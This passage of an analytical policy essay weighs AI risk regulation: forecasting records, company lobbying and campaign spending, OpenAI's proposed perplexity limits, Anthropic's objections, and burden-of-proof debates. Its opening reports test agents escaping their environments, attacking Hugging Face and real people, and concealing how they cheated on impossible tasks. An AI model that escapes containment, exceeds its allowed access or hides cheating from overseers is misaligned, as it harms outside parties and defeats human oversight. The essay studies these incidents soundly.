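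Poor security partly explains the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Government testers also made mistakes. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for one of its tests, and some of them took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened access and added live monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

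Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why 700 of them attacked it. METR found that many of the tasks were impossible and that the agents were trying to hide how they had cheated. These findings contradict Jerry Kaplan's more relaxed account, in which the agents finished their task and reported the results.

These two explanations imply different outcomes in 2027. If poor isolation was the main cause, such incidents should become rare as companies fix their test environments, even while the models improve. If the models' behaviour was the main cause, the models should keep causing trouble wherever they have legitimate internet access, including in ordinary office work. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to do the same things in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. Regulators could check this if companies had to report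 incidents from everyday use as well as from tests.

### Foreseeable and speculative harm in court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to contain models it knew to be dangerous. It calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about the hack and strengthened its safeguards.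 No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a sensible person in the defendant's position would have guarded against that kind of harm, even if nobody predicted the exact event or gave a probability. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone*, a 1983 California case, an allegedly drunk driver's car had hit a man in a phone booth. The telephone company said it could not have foreseen this. The state's Supreme Court decided that a jury might disagree, partly because a car had hit a booth in the same place before.

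A claim is speculative when there is too little evidence for it. A court will not usually award money for a loss a claimant can only guess at, because the loss may never happen or may turn out much smaller. A danger can therefore be foreseeable in general while a claim about its size remains speculative. Anyone can foresee that a badly guarded AI agent might break into a company's network, but nobody has the evidence to show that this will cost the economy $100 billion next year.

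Courts usually consider whether a harm was foreseeable only once it has happened, and a company's earlier warnings can then count against it. Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In court, those warnings may help prove that OpenAI knew about the danger. This legal risk weakens the idea that companies could only gain from warning about risks, but it also gives them a reason to say less about them.

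If California wins, it will have shown that OpenAI should have prevented a break-in, but not that permanent loss of control is likely. Bonta quotes OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but this is the most speculative part of his case, and the state can win without it.

### How the forecasters did

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which participants answered questions about the next few years as well as about extinction. The near-term questions offer another check, because some of the forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison for 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

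Both groups underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests, and to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
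| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts as a group were less wrong and more worried, but when the institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero. The test therefore gives little reason to trust worried forecasters more. Since the 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, it mostly measures general forecasting skill and could miss a special talent for understanding AI.

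The energy questions suggest another reason for caution about the experts: their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about new technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

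Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Still, a legislator who wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years might start with a graph of recent progress, which is roughly what Newsom asked for in his veto message.

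A separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the very long run than for this century. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, so the predictions that came with a date are worth checking.

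### Predictions that failed

Some prominent warnings have passed their dates:

- In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote on the website Edge that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, nothing had happened that most people would describe that way.
- In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that within two to three years there was a substantial risk of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack had followed by July 2026. He was forecasting an ability and not an attack, so he may have been partly right, but the public evidence does not show it.

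Geoffrey Hinton's best-known mistaken prediction was about AI's abilities. He said in 2016 that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still needed them in 2021.

The sceptics' worst mistakes also concern what AI can do. Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and it later reached that standard.

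One warning from the SB 1047 debate has proved more accurate. The bill's promoters said in 2024 that models trained in the next couple of years might have the dangerous abilities the bill described. The Zero Energy result largely confirms this for cyberattacks, but the question is still open for biological weapons.

In these examples, the people who warned of harm expected it too early, while the sceptics underestimated how soon new abilities would arrive. Both mistakes are possible at once because a model may be able to do damage for years before anyone allows or directs it to. But a short list like this is a poor sample, since people remember their opponents' worst predictions. The tournament is better evidence because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. Its next results are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is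 artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

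## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

An AI company that warns of danger has to take a position whenever a legislature considers a law about that danger, so people can check the charge of self-interest against the company's actions. If Sacks and Andreessen are right about regulatory capture, the companies that warn would likely back binding rules and resist exemptions for small developers. If the warnings mostly serve a company's reputation, it would likely talk about danger in general but oppose or weaken particular bills. A company that believes its own warnings would likely back rules that cost it money, even if they spare its smaller competitors. Most companies probably have mixed motives, but the record since 2023 is long enough to compare with these predictions.

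### OpenAI and licences

The best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a policy paper the same month that also called for licensing the most capable models. Licensing has long been used to keep competitors out, because firms that already hold licences benefit when new ones are delayed.

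Within days, Altman responded on Twitter to the suspicion that licensing was a plot by the big companies. He wrote that regulation should start above a capability threshold and leave open models and small start-ups alone. Under that version, a start-up that built an app on someone else's model would need no licence, though a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would. The big companies also disagreed about licensing. Google did not want a licensing agency, and told the federal government in June 2023 that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields.

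In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper about the draft AI Act, according to European Commission documents that TIME reported on in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict requirements. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, asking for the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a risky use. Andrew Ng makes the same argument with his blender example. The final Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable, but it doesn't class those models as high-risk.

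The timing of the paper weakens the evidence that OpenAI was warning about AI in public while resisting regulation in private. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and before releasing ChatGPT. The high-risk rules also mostly covered uses such as hiring and credit, so a person could oppose that label for GPT-3 and still want licences to prevent a catastrophe.

In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed system of government approval before release would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for licences, a form of government approval. Somebody who wanted licences to keep out competitors would have kept asking for them, particularly as OpenAI had more serious competitors by 2025. The charge of regulatory capture fits what OpenAI requested in 2023 but little of what it has requested since.

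### State laws that spare small developers

The main state laws on frontier AI exempt small developers from most of their duties. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, after amendments that Governor Hochul requested. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass both laws and SB 315 in Illinois.

His account leaves out Anthropic's early hesitation about the RAISE Act. In June 2025, just after New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the bill, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that it was broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic praised the law in December, after Governor Hochul signed it. A company that wanted to drive out small rivals would not normally voice concern for them in public, although large firms do sometimes use small ones as a pretext for opposing a bill they dislike.

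OpenAI tried to make SB 53 less demanding. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already committed to both, so this change would have left it with few new duties. OpenAI accepted the bill after it passed, and in December it spoke well of the RAISE Act while calling for a federal law.

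Thresholds based on computing power also protect small developers, but they can exempt large ones as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than the 10^26 operations that SB 53 sets as its threshold. As worded, the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report for each of those models, though it does so anyway. The law, which Anthropic supported, therefore requires less of the company than lawmakers presumably intended. This benefits Anthropic but does not shut out competitors, who can use the same gap.

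### Anthropic's request for stricter rules

In his June essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked only for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous, but it was unclear how, or how best to test for the danger, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Opponents of SB 1047 used the same uncertainty to argue for waiting, but Amodei argued for disclosure because it would give legislators evidence for a better law. He decided that this evidence was available when Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a model could do to computer security.

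Anthropic now wants an outside tester to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of the AI system
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. A public agency could do the testing, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei compares the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

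This proposal comes closer than Anthropic's other domestic proposals to what Sacks described. A challenger just above the threshold would face the same testing costs as Anthropic with far less revenue. How serious this disadvantage is depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays the testers.

But if Anthropic only wanted to burden its rivals, it could have found a way that was safer for itself. The power to block a release would threaten Anthropic more than almost any other company, since its models are among the most capable and would be the first to fail a test of dangerous abilities. In 2026, the officials using that power would also have worked for a president who called the warnings a hoax. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism, which suggests that he has considered this risk.

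### State laws, lawsuits and chips

The companies disagree more clearly about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from hundreds of proposed state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year block on state AI rules. Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

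Amodei opposed the ten-year block in a 2025 newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in Weinberg, *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). He has kept to that position, arguing that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states can go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

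Amodei's position on lawsuits matters for the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can ask for a single federal law, comply with it, and cite its compliance in court when somebody is hurt. Amodei is asking for a law that would still let states set stricter rules and let injured customers sue Anthropic. He would limit liability to companies that fail to take reasonable care, which was the standard in SB 1047, and in 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to weaken that bill's enforcement.

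Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it warns about AI to get rules that hurt its rivals, have their strongest case on chip export controls rather than SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei endorses three bills in Congress that would tighten these controls. Limits on selling advanced chips to China cost Anthropic little, slow its Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. But people with no stake in Anthropic also support these limits on national-security grounds, so Amodei may well be right about them.

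### The record company by company

The table lists each company's statements about catastrophic AI risk alongside its actions on particular laws. Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz seldom warn of catastrophe, so their actions are not evidence for or against a theory about why companies give such warnings.

| Company | On the danger | On particular laws | Which charge fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licences in 2023 and limits on capability in 2026 | Lobbied to narrow the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; asked for relief from state laws; accepted SB 53 and the RAISE Act after they passed | Reputation |
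| Anthropic | Amodei gives frequent and specific warnings | Backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315; opposed the ten-year block on state laws; wants tighter chip exports | Neither on safety laws, capture in part on chips |
| Google | The head of its AI laboratory signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Opposed a licensing agency and SB 1047; asked for preemption | Reputation, on thin evidence |
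| Microsoft | Called for licences in 2023 | Lobbied to narrow the EU AI Act; its lobbyists backed the block on state laws | Reputation, on thin evidence |
| Meta | Its former chief scientist dismisses the danger | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU code of practice; funds campaigns against state AI laws | Not tested |
| Nvidia | Huang calls predictions of doom unscientific | Opposes separate state laws and export controls | Not tested |
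| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen mocks the warnings | Opposed SB 1047; funds a campaign network against state AI laws | Not tested |

The reputation charge fits OpenAI well but does not prove that its warnings are insincere. A company that honestly wanted one strong federal law would also resist a collection of state laws. OpenAI (2026) listed frontier model safety first under the safety heading of its June policy agenda. Its support for, or opposition to, a specific federal bill that would bind it, with penalties, would distinguish these explanations. None of the federal bills it endorsed in 2024 would have imposed SB 1047's duties on it.

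The evidence on Google and Microsoft is weaker because less of it comes from the companies' own statements. A researcher who signs a one-sentence statement about extinction doesn't commit their employer to anything, and a newspaper report on lobbyists cannot show how hard a company pushed.

### Campaign money

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, wants light national rules in place of state ones. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The opposing network, Public First, supports safety laws, and Anthropic announced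 a $20 million gift to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis of campaign filings for The Intercept (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. He lost his primary in June. Because money was spent both for and against him, nobody can say how much the spending hurt him, and Bores said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

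Bores's defeat is awkward for OpenAI, which had praised the RAISE Act when it became law, because Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future, the network that made Bores its first target. Brockman gives in his own name, and Sledge traces much of the network's money to an executive and investors, not to OpenAI itself. Campaign Legal Center, however, lists the company among the industry's donors. A state legislator considering the next AI bill may not care much whether the money comes from the company or from one of its executives.

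The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The best-known of the advertisements do not mention AI risk. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One from Think Big, which belongs to the Leading the Future network, promoted a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA". Another ad promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

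Unlike the tobacco companies, which used their advertisements to dispute the science, the people paying for these advertisements did not use them to tell voters that the danger from AI was speculative. They seem to have decided that talking about AI would not win votes, and Sledge describes a backlash against the industry in both parties. Their donations may still make members of Congress reluctant to regulate.

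### What companies tell federal regulators

Companies also try to influence federal agencies. An agency considering a new rule usually publishes a proposal or a list of questions, and anyone may respond in writing. Critics of the industry fear "information capture", in which well-funded firms overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 40 federal consultations about AI, run by ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. That left 2,664. They used a language model to pick out every source a comment cited, checked its work against comments that they had labelled by hand, and counted the citations. Longer comments naturally cite more, so the comparison adjusts for length:

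| Type of commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 |
| Businesses | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 |

The gap was widest for scientific research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies do in public health, but found no reliable difference. 38 organisations made more than half of all self-citations, and civil society groups were the most common type among them.

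Companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence in public comments. Trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as individual firms did, so firms may leave some of the citations to the groups that represent them. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which an analysis of public comments would miss.

Tran and colleagues suggest that the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since businesses supply so little evidence themselves, but the data can't support that. The business category includes every kind of firm that wrote about AI, so the companies demanding better evidence may not be the ones that cite little. A developer can also describe its own test results without citing anything. Most importantly, the researchers counted citations without examining what each one was for, so the study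 doesn't show how often businesses used uncertainty about catastrophic risk to argue against a rule.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further than Altman had in 2023, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

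Those omissions are what we would expect if the reputation charge were true, since a company can safely promise to respect a limit that nobody has set. But OpenAI did give up some secrecy when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its internal scores on the proposed measure. He admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI also reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

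Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to the word that actually comes next at each step. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the right word a probability of one in four, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

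Pachocki proposes that each company stop at agreed levels of this score, among other measures, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. A ceiling of this kind tends to stop the leading company first. The score is hard to dispute once everybody uses the same text and counts words the same way. The proposal would not require anyone to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

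Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity is not enough. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not measure what the model gains from later reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

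Kaplan's second reason is that a company could cheat with almost no downside by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. He admits that flaws in some of Anthropic's own training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

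These are good objections, and the first rests on numbers that other researchers can check. Kaplan also suggests tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, so the objections don't read like an attempt to escape limits altogether. A limit on all these measures would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on, because testers have much more room to disagree about what counts as evading a monitor than about a logarithm.

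### The model Anthropic held back

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Amodei confirms this in a passage of his November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

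Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Anthropic accepted this setback though no law required it, which neither the capture charge nor the reputation charge predicts very well.

The law that Amodei outlined in November rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has also voluntarily promised to wait 14. He could argue that a company waiting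 alone falls behind, whereas a law would delay every company equally. That is reasonable, but a company that wanted credit for a rule it was barely following would make the same argument.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Shareholders may have thought that the delay would cost little or that a reputation for safety would bring in customers, but one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

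The delay also applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can still use reinforcement learning to improve its existing models. Kaplan found the same gap in OpenAI's proposal.

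## Who should have to prove their case

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a new model if outside tests show an unacceptable risk. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to block the model, so the company could release it if the tests were inconclusive. A law could instead allow a release only if the tests show that the risk is acceptable, and then the same inconclusive results would keep the model off the market.

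### One rule and a range of estimates

Suppose, with invented figures again, that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and that a safety rule costing $1 billion would cut the risk by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit is $100 billion times the probability of the disaster, so the rule pays for itself if that probability is above 1%. Experts in this example put the probability anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

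| Probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest estimate) | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 0.71% (geometric mean) | $0.71 billion | −$0.29 billion |
| 1% (break-even) | $1 billion | 0 |
| 2.55% (arithmetic mean) | $2.55 billion | +$1.55 billion |
| 5% (highest estimate) | $5 billion | +$4 billion |

If supporters of the rule bear the burden of proof, regulators act only when the whole range lies above 1%, so here they do nothing. If developers bear it, regulators act unless the whole range lies below 1%, so here they regulate. The expert estimates are the same in both cases, and only the burden of proof changes the decision. Real forecasts can also fall on both sides of a threshold, as the two groups' medians did in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

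Averaging the lowest and highest estimates doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is 2.55%, which is high enough to support the rule. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 0.71%, which is too low to support it. The geometric mean is about seven times the lowest estimate and a seventh of the highest.

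The arithmetic mean is better for this decision because it gives the expected loss if the two estimates are equally likely to be right. The geometric mean is a reasonable summary of opinion when experts' estimates tend to be several times too high or too low, but it understates the expected loss because it gives little weight to the chance that the high estimate is right.

A single expert can also easily change either average. If the more optimistic expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other expert thinks. The arithmetic mean barely changes in that case, but a single estimate above 2% lifts it over the threshold even when the other is zero.

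### Who gains from a wide range

When supporters of a rule bear the burden of proof, opponents need only one respectable expert who puts the risk below 1%, and don't have to convince anyone that the danger is small. They can pay people to raise doubts, as the tobacco companies did, or quote honest doubters who have never taken industry money. When developers bear the burden, supporters need only one respectable expert who puts the risk above 1%, so they gain by promoting the most alarming estimate they can find.

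Both tactics get easier as legislators consult more people, because adding an expert can widen the range of risk estimates but never narrow it. People then argue over who counts as an expert. As long as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton both count, for most rules some estimates will be above the level of risk that would justify the rule and others below it.

Developers have the models and can study them, while campaigners mostly cannot. If doubt about the risk counts in developers' favour, the people best able to reduce that doubt have a reason not to.

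*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes how the burden of proof worked in the American chemical industry. A 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. In practice, the agency also had to gather a good deal of information about a chemical before it could order a company to test it. Companies responded by not studying their own products, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "strategic ignorance". After 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce, and the agency had restricted five. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

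European law took the opposite approach, with a principle called "no data, no market". A company must submit basic safety data before it can sell a chemical in the European Union in volumes of ten tons or more. Chemicals suit Sachs's argument, and he was campaigning for that kind of reform, but the incentive he describes doesn't depend on the industry.

### When ignorance itself counts against a product

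In its strongest form, the burden of proof on developers makes a risk intolerable simply because nobody can quantify it. The United Nations came close to this position in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that where possible harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed" (quoted in Sunstein 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

A serious argument for this starts with nuclear regulators, who commonly set a limit on the risk from a plant, as *Taking control* (2023) points out in a proposal for AI. An operator who cannot say whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred cannot claim to be within the limit. Few people would board an aircraft if its engineers disagreed about the chance of a crash by a factor of 50, which is the spread in the invented example.

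But anyone can make a risk unquantifiable by imagining a failure that nobody has studied. Supporters of a ban would gain by refusing to give a number. A developer who honestly published a wide margin of error would do worse than a rival who made up a narrow one. Competitors could use the argument too. Sunstein says that European farmers invoked precaution to hold back American rivals, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An AI company could invoke precaution against open models, since nobody can predict what strangers will do with a model they have downloaded.

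The argument also works against the ban, because nobody can quantify the ban's risks either. It might block an AI system that would have found a cure for a disease, or leave the technology to a less careful country. If every unquantified risk is intolerable, then the ban is intolerable too.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Lawyers have argued about this since the 1980s as part of the debate over the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

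Sunstein, a legal scholar who later oversaw federal regulation in Barack Obama's White House, accepts the weak version but considers it a truism. It doesn't settle the invented example, because the rule is cost-effective only if the probability is above 1%, and the experts disagree about whether it is.

The strong version, as Sachs defines it, makes regulation the default for any activity that poses a serious threat, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. It shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to carry on the activity, who must show why they should be allowed to.

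Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because there are risks on every side. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs away from patients, but it also delays drugs that would have saved some of them. A principle that forbids creating a risk therefore forbids both requiring the tests and not requiring them. He thinks people find the principle useful only because they ignore some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. By the same reasoning, people would worry more about an AI takeover, which films have made easy to picture, than about the unidentified patients who will die because AI research went more slowly.

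Sachs answers that the strong version already applies throughout American law without causing paralysis. Nuclear power plants need licences, pesticide makers must show that their products are acceptably safe, and large factories need permits for what they put into the air. None of these laws requires proof of zero risk. This is a good reply to the claim that the principle can't guide decisions, since a legislature can choose which danger to treat as the default concern and how much evidence to require. But the principle gives little help in making those choices. Sachs accepts that it should apply only where there is credible evidence of a serious threat. He also accepts that it is the wrong approach to many risks, such as those that affect a few people who can sue afterwards.

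*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, goes much further and argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI. It bases this obligation on the precautionary principle combined with the human right to life, and holds that AI's benefits cannot justify delay. The legal basis is shaky because, as the article's own notes record, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The argument about benefits is also open to Sunstein's objection, because some of those benefits are lives saved.

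### Medicines and kettles

A new kettle, unlike a new medicine, can go on sale in the United States without anyone's permission. If it turns out to be dangerous, the government can order a recall and people it injures can sue.

Congress tightened drug regulation in stages. After an untested antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 people in the 1930s, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. At first, an application succeeded automatically unless the agency objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the agency's approval. Legislators could use the 1938 arrangement as a middle course for AI. A developer would submit its evidence and could go ahead unless the regulator objected in time. The regulator would still have to identify any problem, but it would no longer have to obtain the information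 itself first.

Opponents of the stricter burden argue partly on grounds of liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must justify a restriction to the people it binds. The science writer Ronald Bailey, whom Sachs quotes, joked that precaution would turn "look before you leap" into applying to a Federal Leaping Commission for a licence. Bailey's point holds when a risk falls only on the person who takes it, but a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk, and they have a claim to liberty as well.

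The harm that mistaken rules can do is a stronger argument. Critics of the precautionary principle have suggested that it would have kept electricity, polio vaccines and antibiotics from the public. Sachs replies that companies have produced antibiotics since the 1940s under exactly this kind of regulation, and that the United States still has the world's most innovative drug industry. But the antibiotics of the 1940s and 1950s came to market under the more lenient rules in force before 1962, which weakens his reply. The industry's success since 1962 is better evidence, though it doesn't show how many drugs companies gave up on.

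The main argument for the stricter burden is that some harm is irreversible. A legislature can repeal a bad rule next year, but it cannot undo a pandemic. This is true of the worst cases, but rules acquire defenders and are often hard to repeal, and delaying a treatment is also irreversible for a patient who dies waiting for it. The remaining difference is scale, because a mistaken AI safety rule could do great harm, but it is hard to see how it could end in human extinction.

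The other argument for making developers prove their case is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did in internal tests. They also often have more capable models than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

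### Whether a developer could prove safety

Several proposals would require AI developers to show that their systems are safe, much as drug companies must for medicines. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds that a regulator sets. They could use technical evidence about the model and evidence about the company, such as how well it guards against theft and responds to emergencies. *Taking control* would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer proved that the system was safe, well understood and controllable.

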